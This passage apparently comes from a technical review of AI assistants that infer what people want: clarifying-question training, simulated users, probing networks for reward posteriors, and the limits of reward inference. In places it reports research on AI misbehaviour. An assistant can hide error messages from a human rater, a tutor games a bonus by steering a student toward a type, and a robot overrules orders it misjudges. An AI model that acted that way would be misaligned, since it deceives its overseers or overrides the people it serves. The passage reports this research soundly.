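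The best version answered 16.5 percent of mathematics questions correctly, compared with 12.5 percent for the original model prompted to ask questions. In another test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53 percent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent, but it also failed to answer 28 percent of clear questions directly, up from 10 percent. In a study with 201 people, user satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher than with the original model and people spent 10.4 percent less time, though some complained that they had to repeat themselves. The reward includes a score for interactivity, so we can't tell how much of the model's questioning arose because the answers were useful.

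M R, Cherep and colleagues avoid this problem in an experiment from October 2026, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant, another model with eight billion parameters, sees the request and can question a simulated user who has the full description. It then writes a description for an image generator, and its only reward is the share of the removed details that this description includes.

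When the assistant could ask one question per missing detail, training raised this share from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. When it could not ask questions, it recovered 14.8 percent before training and 13.6 percent after. Training had therefore improved its questions but not its guesses. The researchers then tested it with 76 people in 456 sessions. Each person tried to reproduce a picture and could stop answering at any time. With the trained assistant, the results matched the pictures more closely and people answered fewer questions.

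Reinforcement learning succeeded here without a separate θ head, though it had failed in Minecraft. Several factors likely explain this. A pretrained language model can already ask questions and predict what people commonly want in a picture. The conversations are short, and the user answers directly. The training program also ran 32 conversations for each request and rewarded each one relative to their average, which removes the noise caused by some requests being harder than others. Finally, the assistant's last action is a description of what the user wants, so rewarding it is close to scoring an estimate of θ.

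Deciding when to stop asking questions was harder. During training, the program set how many questions the assistant asked. When the trained assistant could decide for itself, it usually stopped too early and recovered fewer details. Its questions were also 22 to 37 words longer than before training, so counting questions understates the effort they require.

### Rewarding the assistant for learning about the user

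In a long conversation, it may be hard to tell which early question led to a good result. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, therefore gave a tutor an additional reward at each turn. The simulated student has one of two preferred learning styles, which the tutor isn't told. After each turn, a separate model reads the conversation and estimates the probability p of the student's true style, u*. The bonus is the increase,

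p_{t+1}(u*) − p_t(u*).

The true style thus affects the reward but is never part of the tutor's input.

Over a whole conversation, these bonuses add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so the tutor gains nothing by prolonging it. When Wan and colleagues instead rewarded the probability itself at every turn, conversations became longer. They cite a theorem that bonuses based on increases don't change which policy is best, but it requires the final probability to be discounted away or reset to zero, and here the tutor keeps the reward for it. The bonus therefore changes the objective, as it had to in this experiment, because the main reward applied the same standard to every conversation, whatever the student's style.

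A language model that compared pairs of conversations judged the tutor trained with the bonus to be better personalised than the one without it 75 percent of the time, but preferred its conversations for overall quality only 40 percent of the time. Using the logarithm of the probability raised the quality figure to 57.5 percent and left personalisation almost unchanged at 74 percent. All the students were simulated.

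Rewarding the tutor for certainty instead of accuracy had a worse effect, because the tutor could earn the bonus by making the student look like a particular type. In one conversation, it insisted on hands-on activities even though the student had asked for stories.

The simulated user can also make the bonus too easy to earn. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for questions whose answers increased the probability it assigned to the user's true goal. If the simulated user revealed the goal in reply to even a vague question, the model could collect the reward without learning to ask useful ones. The researchers replaced this user with one that gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. In simulated customer service, the trained model raised an agent's success rate from 15.4 to 17.8 percent.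 The model also helped with airline bookings, although it had trained only on retail tasks.

### Simulated users and real ones

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the simulated user matters. They trained copies of the same assistant with the same judges and changed only the simulated user. The judges saw the user's goal, but the assistant didn't. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person, and another was trained on messages that real people wrote to chatbots.

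In a writing study, 283 participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the untrained one only 50.6 percent of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user 58.1 percent of the time. Using a larger model for the simulated user significantly improved the assistant only when that user was the realistic one. In Minecraft, too, assistants did better when their simulated humans were based on human data.

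Both Wu and colleagues and M R and colleagues used role-playing users, yet their assistants helped real people. The kind of task may explain part of the difference. In a separate test, Suh and colleagues found that realistic users helped most in creative writing and had no significant benefit in mathematics and programming. Someone describing a picture in front of them also has less freedom in how to reply than someone writing a story. But the kind of task doesn't explain Wu and colleagues' success, because their study with people also involved writing. Their larger model and different reward may have mattered.

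Newer simulated users are designed to represent people's reasons as well as their words. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains them on conversations in which people reported why they sent each message. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) takes another approach, using existing text to train an assistant to increase a person's ability to bring about changes they might want, without inferring a particular reward. In programming tasks, this assistant raised a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192 percent compared with an assistant trained by imitation.

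### Calculating whether to ask

An assistant can also reason explicitly about θ without any special training. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, do this with a method called REVOIR. If acting ends the conversation, the assistant compares

V_act(b) = max_a { Σ_θ b(θ) R(a; θ) − cost of a }

V_ask(b) = E[ V_act(b′) ] − cost of asking and answering.

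Here b contains the current probabilities of the user's possible goals, and b′ contains the probabilities after an answer. The assistant asks only if V_ask is higher.

When the penalty for the wrong drink in the kitchen is 5, the assistant does best to abstain after one reach for tea, so V_act is 0. A truthful answer would guarantee a reward of 1, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 1. After two reaches for tea, V_act is about 0.65, so asking is worthwhile only if it reduces the reward by less than 0.35.

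REVOIR can only approximate this calculation when goals are expressed in ordinary language. In the question-answering tests, a language model proposes five possible goals and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to several questions and estimates how much asking each question would improve the assistant's action. The assistant has access only to the conversation and its surroundings, and is trained without a reward.

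Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of some users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 59 percent of those users' preferences and 56 percent of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about half of users' preferences.

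The calculation also adapts when users can correct a mistake afterwards, because their reaction to an action then reveals what they wanted. In ambiguous question-answering tasks with a small language model, REVOIR adapted by asking fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall, while the other methods needed more. Ordinary reasoning models didn't balance asking and acting well. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, asked very few questions when set to reason for longer.

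REVOIR has not been tested with real users. It also looks only one question ahead, so it undervalues a question whose main use is to make a better second question possible. But it represents its guesses about the user's goal in words, which a person can read and correct. The policy head of the Minecraft assistant doesn't output such guesses, so finding out what it has inferred requires looking inside the network.

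## Is there an estimate of the reward inside the network?

An assistant can be useful without estimating what the person wants (θ). For example, filling the kettle helps both tea drinkers and coffee drinkers. Good performance is evidence that the assistant estimates θ only if the right action depends on θ, and even then the assistant may only be counting the person's reaches. Stronger evidence comes from examining the network's internal activity and, ideally, changing it.

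### Help without inference

Some assistants rely entirely on help that suits many goals. *AvE* (2020) and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) train assistants to increase a person's *empowerment*, which means how much the person's actions affect what happens later. The 2024 method measures this as the mutual information

I(a^H; s⁺ | s),

where s is the current state, a^H is the person's current action and s⁺ is the state at a random later time. Suppose the tea and the coffee are in a locked cupboard. The person gets no drink whichever way they reach, so their action carries 0 bits of information about the outcome. If the assistant unlocks the cupboard, the reach determines the drink. It then carries 1 bit if the person is equally likely to reach for either container. An assistant rewarded for these bits learns to unlock the cupboard, which is the right thing to do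 for both kinds of drinker.

During training, one part of the system learns to predict later states, both with and without the person's current action as an input. The assistant earns reward when knowing that action makes the later state easier to predict. Nothing in this process estimates the person's reward function.

The 2024 work tested the method in the cooking game Overcooked with a simulated cook trained by imitation. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.3 with the empowerment method, compared with 39.2 when the assistant inferred a reward function and 69.3 when it moved at random. Empowerment also did best in the other two kitchens. But the assistant that inferred rewards never did much better than random movement in any kitchen, so we can't tell much from the comparison about what good inference could achieve. *AvE* acknowledges that its method can't outperform an assistant that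 is told the goal.

The 2024 paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, more empowerment raises a lower bound on the person's average reward. One assumption is that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states. The result holds only on average across goals, so the assistant may still obstruct a particular one. In the paper's example, a family that decides to have a child can then travel to fewer places, so an assistant that maximised their options might hinder that choice.

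Even this system may contain information about the person's goal. Someone walking towards the stove will probably end up there, so a good predictor of later states partly predicts what the person is trying to do. Finding information about a goal in a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses it as an estimate of the reward.

### Comparing a network's memory with the exact posterior

Mikulik and colleagues, whose trained networks behaved almost exactly like the calculated Bayesian solutions, also compared the two internally. A recurrent network and a Bayesian agent both update an internal state after each input, so the researchers trained a small network to translate the states of one into the states of the other. They then checked how close the translated states were to the real ones and whether both led to the same outputs.

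Translating the networks' states into Bayesian states worked well on both measures, so the networks held enough information to recover the posterior. Translating Bayesian states into network states often gave the wrong outputs. The researchers suggest that this is because the networks keep distinctions that a Bayesian agent discards. When predicting a biased coin, for example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same posterior, but a network may store them differently. A translator can't turn one Bayesian state into two different network states.

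The slot-machine networks in this study received the payout of each pull as an input. The prediction networks received no rewards but were trained on the accuracy of their predictions.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, used an indirect test, also with agents that observed their rewards. In one task, only one of two arms gave a reward, and it did so on every pull. An ordinary recurrent agent kept its memory for all ten pulls. The researchers erased another agent's memory after each pull, but told it which arm was the rewarding one from the second pull on. Both agents averaged 9.5 points, the highest expected score when the first pull is a guess. Alver and Precup conclude that the ordinary agent's memory carries a belief about which task it faces. But a single pull reveals the rewarding arm in this task, so the posterior probability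 for each arm is always 0, ½ or 1. An agent that remembered only "left" or "right" could score just as well, and the researchers didn't read the memory itself.

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the translation test to tasks in which beliefs change more gradually. In one task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and treasure is behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the treasure door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening for the tiger. The task resembles the kitchen problem in which a wrong drink is heavily penalised and the assistant may hold back. These agents also received rewards as inputs, but the reward for listening is always −1, so while they listened, they could infer where the tiger was only from the unreliable sounds.

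Networks trained only on reward came close to the best possible return in the easier versions, but their memories did not match the posterior well. Kuo and colleagues also trained networks whose memory had to predict the next observation and reward. Their states were closer to the posterior, and they performed better when the task changed. In a version where the tiger moves, both kinds of network trained with sounds that were right 70 percent of the time. When the researchers raised the accuracy to 80 percent, the predictive networks averaged −15.9 and the others −25.6.

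Training on reward alone can produce nearly optimal behaviour without a compact posterior. In an assistance game, training the network to predict the person's next action might have a similar benefit. This would not require the true θ as a training target, as the θ head in the Minecraft system does.

### What a probe can find

A *probe* is a small model that predicts some quantity from a network's internal activity. The researcher freezes the network's weights and records its activity in many episodes, then trains the probe on some of the recordings and tests it on the rest. When θ has two possible values, a linear probe estimates the logarithm of the odds as

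w·h + b,

where h is the list of numbers in the network's memory, w is a list of weights and b is a constant.

The probe can learn to predict either θ or the exact posterior. The posterior is usually the better target, because the person's actions may not reveal θ. If people in the kitchen reach correctly 80 percent of the time, no probe should predict the drink more accurately than that after one reach. Higher accuracy would mean that θ had leaked into the network's inputs in some other way.

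Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied networks that received only observations and their own past actions. In one task, the agent walks down a corridor and turns left or right to find treasure. It sees the treasure's side only at the start and has to remember it. They estimated the mutual information between the network's memory and the exact posterior over the agent's position and the treasure's side. In a corridor of length 50, the maximum was 6.67 bits, and the best networks reached about 6.5. Position can account for at most 5.67 bits, so on these estimates at least 0.8 bits concerned the side.

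The network tracked this hidden reward parameter without receiving rewards as inputs. However, the environment revealed the parameter directly, so the agent did not have to infer it from anyone's behaviour. The measure also detects information in any form, even if the rest of the network cannot use it.

That limitation matters because even a network with random weights can hold a record of its inputs. In the slot-machine tasks, Mikulik and colleagues could often translate an untrained network's states into Bayesian ones about as accurately as a trained network's. A random recurrent network tends to reach a different memory state for each history, and a flexible translator can then compute the posterior from that state. In the kitchen example, a probe could likewise compute the number of reaches from the assistant's memory even if the assistant had never computed it.

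Researchers can guard against this by using simple probes and comparing the results with those from an untrained network, or from a probe that sees only the raw inputs. As another check, Lambrechts and colleagues added random quantities unrelated to reward, and found that information about these fell during training while information about the maze rose. A network that stored everything would not show this pattern.

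*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) shows why the raw inputs are a useful comparison. A probe of a network's first layer predicted which landmark other agents would end up at with 50 to 70 percent accuracy. Predictions from the raw observations were numerically worse, but the observations already contained all the relevant information. The probe did better than chance even at the first step, before the other agents' movements could have revealed much.

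### Probing agents that work with a partner

The closest existing study of an assistant is *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, by Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025). They trained an agent to make soup in Overcooked with partners who differed in how quickly they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agent could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do. It trained only on reward for the soup, and its network received a view of the kitchen as input, but not the reward.

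The researchers then used linear probes to try to predict each partner's speed from the agent's memory, across 46 partners in five kitchens. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than one trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the agent worked with the partner. It was highest for agents that had trained with varied partners, and much lower for agents that couldn't assign jobs and so had less use for the information.

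Accuracy also rose for an agent that had trained with one unchanging partner and never had a reason to tell partners apart, so some of the information was probably incidental. The probes also received the average of the agent's memory over all steps so far, which could combine evidence that the agent itself had not combined at any single step. The hidden quantity was the partner's ability. Every partner was making soup for the same reward, so the study doesn't show that the agent could infer what someone wanted.

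In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for goals that a network could infer only from behaviour. They trained a network to predict what came next in recordings of simulated agents that visited coloured squares in various orders. The recordings contained observations and actions but no rewards or goals. There were four possible subgoals, each a pair of squares to visit. Linear probes identified the current subgoal about 30 percent of the time in the early layers and about 50 percent from the middle of the network onwards. The probability that the probes gave to the correct subgoal grew as the agent moved.

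Training a network only to predict behaviour can therefore make it keep track of someone's goal. But this network had to predict what each agent would do, without helping anyone, whereas an assistant needs only the information about the goal that affects its own choices.

### Changing what the network holds

A probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can edit the internal activity so that the probe's output changes, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

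Kobayashi and colleagues trained a separate edit for each subgoal. By switching the edits on in the right order, they made the network complete subgoals in a new order and in longer sequences than any in its training. The edits worked best in the middle of the network, although the probes could read the subgoal from the middle to the end. Because the researchers trained the edits to produce the right behaviour, the edits' success shows that the network is easy to steer. It is weaker evidence that the network normally acts on the information the probes found.

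Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, connected the two more closely by using the probe's weights as the edit. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets. For each square, linear probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter that square, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Their predictions also improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps. The board hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come from the network's computation.

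Bush and colleagues then built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. To make the agent take the long route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activity for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route, and how often it did so after random edits of similar size.

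| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe's direction | Agent's route, random direction | Box's route, probe's direction | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits varied widely in their effect, but the probe's directions worked better on average in every case. The edit marked only the beginning of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest. This is good evidence that the agent, which took the board as input, acts on an internal plan, but not that it estimates a reward, because the reward in Sokoban is the same in every puzzle.

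An edit can also fail because it is too crude. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied a similar network and adjusted the size of each edit until the probe's output reached a chosen level. On standard difficult puzzles, only this more precise method affected behaviour. In November 2026, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) described work of this kind on sequential decisions as still limited to toy environments or static settings.

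### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have probed an assistant for a reward parameter that it could infer only from a person's actions. The slot-machine assistant of Chan and colleagues would suit such a study, because it sees the person's suggestions but never the payouts. The Minecraft assistant is less suitable, because its training used the house plan as a target.

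The two-drink kitchen task would allow a clean test, but not in its simplest version. When everyone is equally reliable, the log-odds of tea are proportional to how many more times people reached for tea than for the other drink, so a probe can't tell whether the network encodes a posterior or just a count of reaches. Three changes would help distinguish the two.

- Some people reach correctly 80 percent of the time and others two thirds of the time, and the assistant is told which at the start. Each reach then multiplies the odds by four or by two. A lead of one reach from the more reliable person gives the same posterior, 0.8, as a lead of two from the less reliable one.
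- The assistant learns the penalty for a wrong drink only after the last reach. It can't decide early whether to serve, so it has to remember how strong the evidence is.
- The assistant also learns only at the end which of two buttons makes tea, so it can't simply remember which button to press.

The researchers would train a recurrent network on reward alone, with neither θ nor the reward as an input, and check that it serves a drink only when the odds in its favour exceed the penalty. They would then record its memory after the last reach, before revealing the penalty and the buttons, and train a linear probe to predict the log-odds. They can calculate the correct log-odds because they chose the prior and the simulated human.

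For comparison, researchers would train the same kind of probe on an untrained network, on the raw list of reaches, and on an assistant rewarded only for filling the kettle. That assistant sees the same reaches but doesn't need them to earn its reward. Researchers should also test the probe on combinations of reliability and lead that were absent from its training data.

Editing the memory would be the decisive step. Suppose the more reliable person reaches for tea twice, so the odds are 16 to 1 and the assistant should serve tea whether the penalty is 3 or 10. Researchers then change the memory until the probe reads 4 to 1. The assistant should now serve at a penalty of 3 but abstain at 10, whereas an edit that only discouraged serving might stop it in both cases. If the person reaches for tea once more after the edit, the odds should return to 16 to 1 and the assistant should serve at 10.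 Random edits of the same size should not produce this pattern.

Researchers could also copy an agent's whole memory from one episode to another. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest this to test whether what an agent has learned about a partner carries over. An assistant given the memory from an episode with two reaches for tea should serve tea even though the current person reached for coffee. This method avoids creating a memory state the network would never produce itself, but it doesn't show which part of the memory matters.

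If the edits work as predicted, the network contains a quantity that functions as a posterior. If the probe succeeds but the edits have no effect, the assistant may not use the information, or the edits may be too crude, as in Sokoban. The network might also store the lead and the person's reliability separately, and compute the posterior from them only when it learns the penalty and has to choose. In that case, separate probes for the lead and the reliability would succeed, but a linear probe for the log-odds would do poorly.

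## When do a person's actions fail to settle the reward?

Even if an assistant's network contained an exact posterior over rewards, it could still be wrong about what the person wants, because the posterior depends on assumptions about how people act on what they want. Without the right assumptions, even unlimited observations of behaviour can leave several rewards equally plausible or make the wrong one look certain.

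### One habit with three explanations

Suppose someone reaches for the tea tin every morning, and the tin stands in front of the coffee jar. The table gives three explanations.

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How the person chooses | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the best option | Making tea |
| 0.8 | 1 | Takes whatever is in front | Making coffee |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the worst option | Making coffee |

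All three would reach for the tea every morning, so watching for longer won't tell them apart. If the coffee jar were moved to the front, the person who acts from habit would reach for it instead. The other two would still reach for the tea, although their rewards for it are exact opposites.

The same ambiguity can arise from a difference in beliefs, which may seem less contrived than a person who always takes the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a poker player, Alice, whose hand loses only if her opponent Bob holds the two remaining tens. She calls, perhaps because she wants Bob's money and has worked out that he is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. Alice is rational in both cases,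 and her two possible rewards are again exact opposites.

### Why simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour a *planner*. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, and the pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because one possible planner returns π for every reward function. The observer in their analysis already knows what the person would do in every state, so more data can't help.

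Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and show that three useless pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
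- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

The proof compares the complexity of each pair with that of π. Applying p to R gives π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. A short program can build each of the three useless pairs from π, so none of them is much more complex than π.

The pair (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats any reward the way p treats its negative, produces the same behaviour as the true pair (p, R), because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Describing it takes little more than adding two minus signs to the true pair. An assistant that adopted −R would work against the person in everything.

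These results assume a programming language in which operations such as negation are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the true pair is more complex than the useless ones. It would have to record the size of every bias, including how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. Critics have objected that one could split the history of the universe into equally useless "laws" and "starting conditions", yet simplicity seems to serve physicists well. This objection weakens the conjecture somewhat, but it doesn't rule out the mirror image. A preference for shorter programs might favour one of the two mirror images by a few bits, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it would favour the right one.

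### Assumptions that could settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

One such assumption is that people have a particular bias. Knowing the bias can make someone's rewards easier to infer than a rational person's, as with the win-stay-lose-shift player. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so their path reveals nothing about those rewards. An optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so their path shows where that reward is.

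Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because they underestimated the work. An observer who assumes that the student overvalues immediate pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

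Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from tasks in which the observer knows the reward. In small grid worlds, they simulated one optimal person and five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, plus a noisy version of each. A neural network used 7,000 tasks with known rewards to learn how a person plans, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Acting on the inferred rewards earned 89.5 percent of the maximum on average. The average was 79.7 percent when the same kind of network assumed Boltzmann choice and 67.0 percent when it assumed perfect choice.

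But the network planned imprecisely. When the person was optimal, it earned 86.9 percent, while an exact planning program earned 98.1 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from imprecise planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their detailed results suggest that the comparison depends on noise. For the six people without noise, the exact program averaged about 96 percent even though it ignored bias, and the learned planner about 87 percent. For the six noisy people, the exact program averaged only 48 percent and the learned planner 92 percent.

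Another version had no known rewards. It started with a planner trained to be optimal, then adjusted that planner to fit the person, and earned 86.4 percent. Without that starting point it earned 2.6 percent, so most of its performance depended on the assumption that people are roughly rational.

Treating the rewards as known is also an assumption, since someone has to decide what the person wanted in those 7,000 tasks, though this is sometimes easy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reward, beliefs and discounting can't all be recovered from behaviour without further restrictions. It adds that beliefs are easier to identify when the reward is obvious, as when a player is serving and wants to win the game. Assistants trained in simulation rely on a stronger assumption, because their designers choose both θ and the simulated human.

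### Ambiguity that matters only after a change

Uncertainty about the reward is harmless if the same action is best under every remaining candidate. Doubling all rewards, for instance, never changes which policy is best. *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if the final Φ is zero or discounted away. The tutor's bonus for learning a student's style had this form. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an expert's behaviour can identify the reward only up to a potential of this kind, even if we know how the environment works and how the expert discounts the future.

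Two rewards may lead to the same behaviour in one situation and different behaviour in another. Suppose a kettle boils half the time and blows a fuse the other half, and someone prefers using it to having a cold drink worth 0.5. Perhaps boiling is worth 2 to them and a blown fuse 0. They would make the same choice if those values were swapped, because the kettle would still be worth 1 on average. Once someone repairs the kettle so that it always boils, the person should use it under the first reward but have the cold drink under the second.

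Even a tiny change can be enough. If boiling were worth −49 and a blown fuse 51, the average would still be 1, but raising the chance of boiling from 50 to 51 percent would lower it to 0. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this. Under the standard models of human choice, a reward inferred in one environment may lead to the wrong policy after any change in the transition probabilities or almost any change in the discount factor. This worst-case result relies on candidate rewards as strange as one that places a high value on blown fuses. A prior that makes such rewards unlikely removes much of the problem, but that prior is another assumption.

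Watching the person in other environments also helps. With a kettle that boils 80 percent of the time, the first two candidates predict average rewards of 1.6 and 0.4, so the person's choices would soon distinguish them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. Its algorithm chooses the environment where a demonstration would be most informative, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. The algorithm assumes the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of noise. If the planner is completely unknown, Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity remains however many environments we observe.

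A person's bias can also look like a difference in the environment. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a person at a slot machine who perceives a payoff of 1 correctly with probability u, and mistakes a payoff of 0 for 1 with probability v. If an arm really pays out with probability μ, the person experiences a payout rate of

ν = v + (u − v)μ.

They behave like an unbiased person whose arms pay out at these rates, so an observer who sees only their choices can never tell the two apart. If u is greater than v, the best arm is the same for both people, and an assistant that only has to find that arm loses nothing by assuming no bias. But suppose u = 1, v = 0.5 and the arms really pay 0.2 and 0.4, which the person experiences as 0.6 and 0.7. If a new option offers a guaranteed 0.5, the person would do better to take it, but an assistant that assumed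 no bias would turn it down.

People with confirmation bias discount failures more when they already trust an arm. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect this bias by interfering so that a trusted arm fails many times in a row. An unbiased person then abandons the arm, while a biased one keeps choosing it. However, the person loses real payoffs during the test, and it can fail to detect biases that don't depend on beliefs. It is still unknown whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias.

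People's judgements also can't reflect what they don't see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider someone who rates software installations from a log in which the assistant can hide error messages. If the person thinks a clean log is equally likely to mean success or a hidden failure, their rating of it reveals only the average of the two rewards, as with the kettle. Lang and colleagues prove that even when we know the person's beliefs exactly, the remaining ambiguity may be a harmless constant or may be large enough to allow arbitrarily high regret.

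Some errors in the model of the person are harmless too. Skalse and Abate show that using the wrong β in the Boltzmann model doesn't change the inferred ranking of policies. The inferred best policy is also right for anyone who takes each action at least occasionally and the best one most often. These results assume the observer knows the person's whole policy. An assistant that must act after seeing only two reaches doesn't know it, which is why a wrong estimate of the person's reliability was harmful in the earlier kitchen example.

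### Means mistaken for ends

People often choose something because of what it leads to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine that Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while an assistant watches. If she likes the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

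They show how damaging this confusion can be with a three-state example. In the waiting state, the agent earns 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. It then reaches the means state, where it gets a reward of −1. From there it can stay, getting −1 again at every step, or move on to the end state, where it gets a large reward M before returning to waiting.

If M is 20 and ε is 1/100, an agent that always moves on waits an average of 100 steps, then spends one step at the means and one at the end, so it earns 19 per 102 steps on average. Suppose the assistant has learned a reward function that is right except that it gives the means 1 instead of −1.

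| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay at the means | −1 | 1 |
| Keep waiting | 0 | 0 |

The assistant stays at the means forever, which is the worst possible policy. It would do the same with any learned reward above about 0.2 for the means, even though the end is worth 20. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the learned reward includes any fixed share of the states' long-term value, however small, the best policy for that reward earns −1 when M is large enough and ε small enough.

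Standard methods can produce this mixture. They learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, and assume that people compare only the rewards within the clips, but people also care about where a clip leaves the agent. When each clip is a single step and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is each state's long-term value plus a constant. Using the same values as a potential would have been harmless, because potential shaping rewards the agent for reaching the means but not for staying there.

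The theorems about bad policies cover only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat but undesirable in itself. They cite an agent that learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. It had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung.

An assistant trained with a simulated human who plans ahead can avoid this error, because Q in the Boltzmann model includes future reward. But its training must include simulated humans who eat vegetables for their health. If every θ in training describes a taste for particular foods, the assistant can only conclude that Alice likes vegetables.

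### Goals that training left out

A trained assistant keeps the prior and the model of the person from its training, and no evidence can raise a prior probability of zero. The assistant therefore tends to mistake a goal that was not in its training set for one that was. The cocoa drinker in the earlier example reached at random, but one who has to move the tea tin to get to the cocoa would mislead the assistant every time. After three such moves, an assistant trained on people who reach correctly 80 percent of the time puts the odds that the person wants tea at 64 to 1 and makes tea.

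Here the assistant is confident because the history is familiar from training. If someone does things that no simulated person did, we can't use the derivation of the best policy to predict how the network will respond, and its response need not resemble Bayesian inference. Assuming the wrong kind of learner already did harm in the slot-machine experiments, even though every goal was possible there. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) likewise warns that assistants which correct a person's actions without explicitly inferring the task may struggle with tasks unlike those in training.

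Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant helped people build houses it had never seen, but each goal was still a house plan. If a player would rather build the house alone, no house plan can express that goal, yet every block they place still looks like evidence about the plan.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) tests what happens when a robot's model of the reward leaves out features that matter. In the simulation, a person repeatedly orders one of ten actions, and the robot can obey or choose another. The reward is a weighted sum of ten features of the action. The robot estimates the weights from the orders, then takes the action with the highest estimated reward. If its model has the right features, it eventually earns more than a robot that always obeys, because it learns to overrule the person's mistakes. If features are missing, it obeys less often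 than it should and can earn less than the obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features does no lasting harm.

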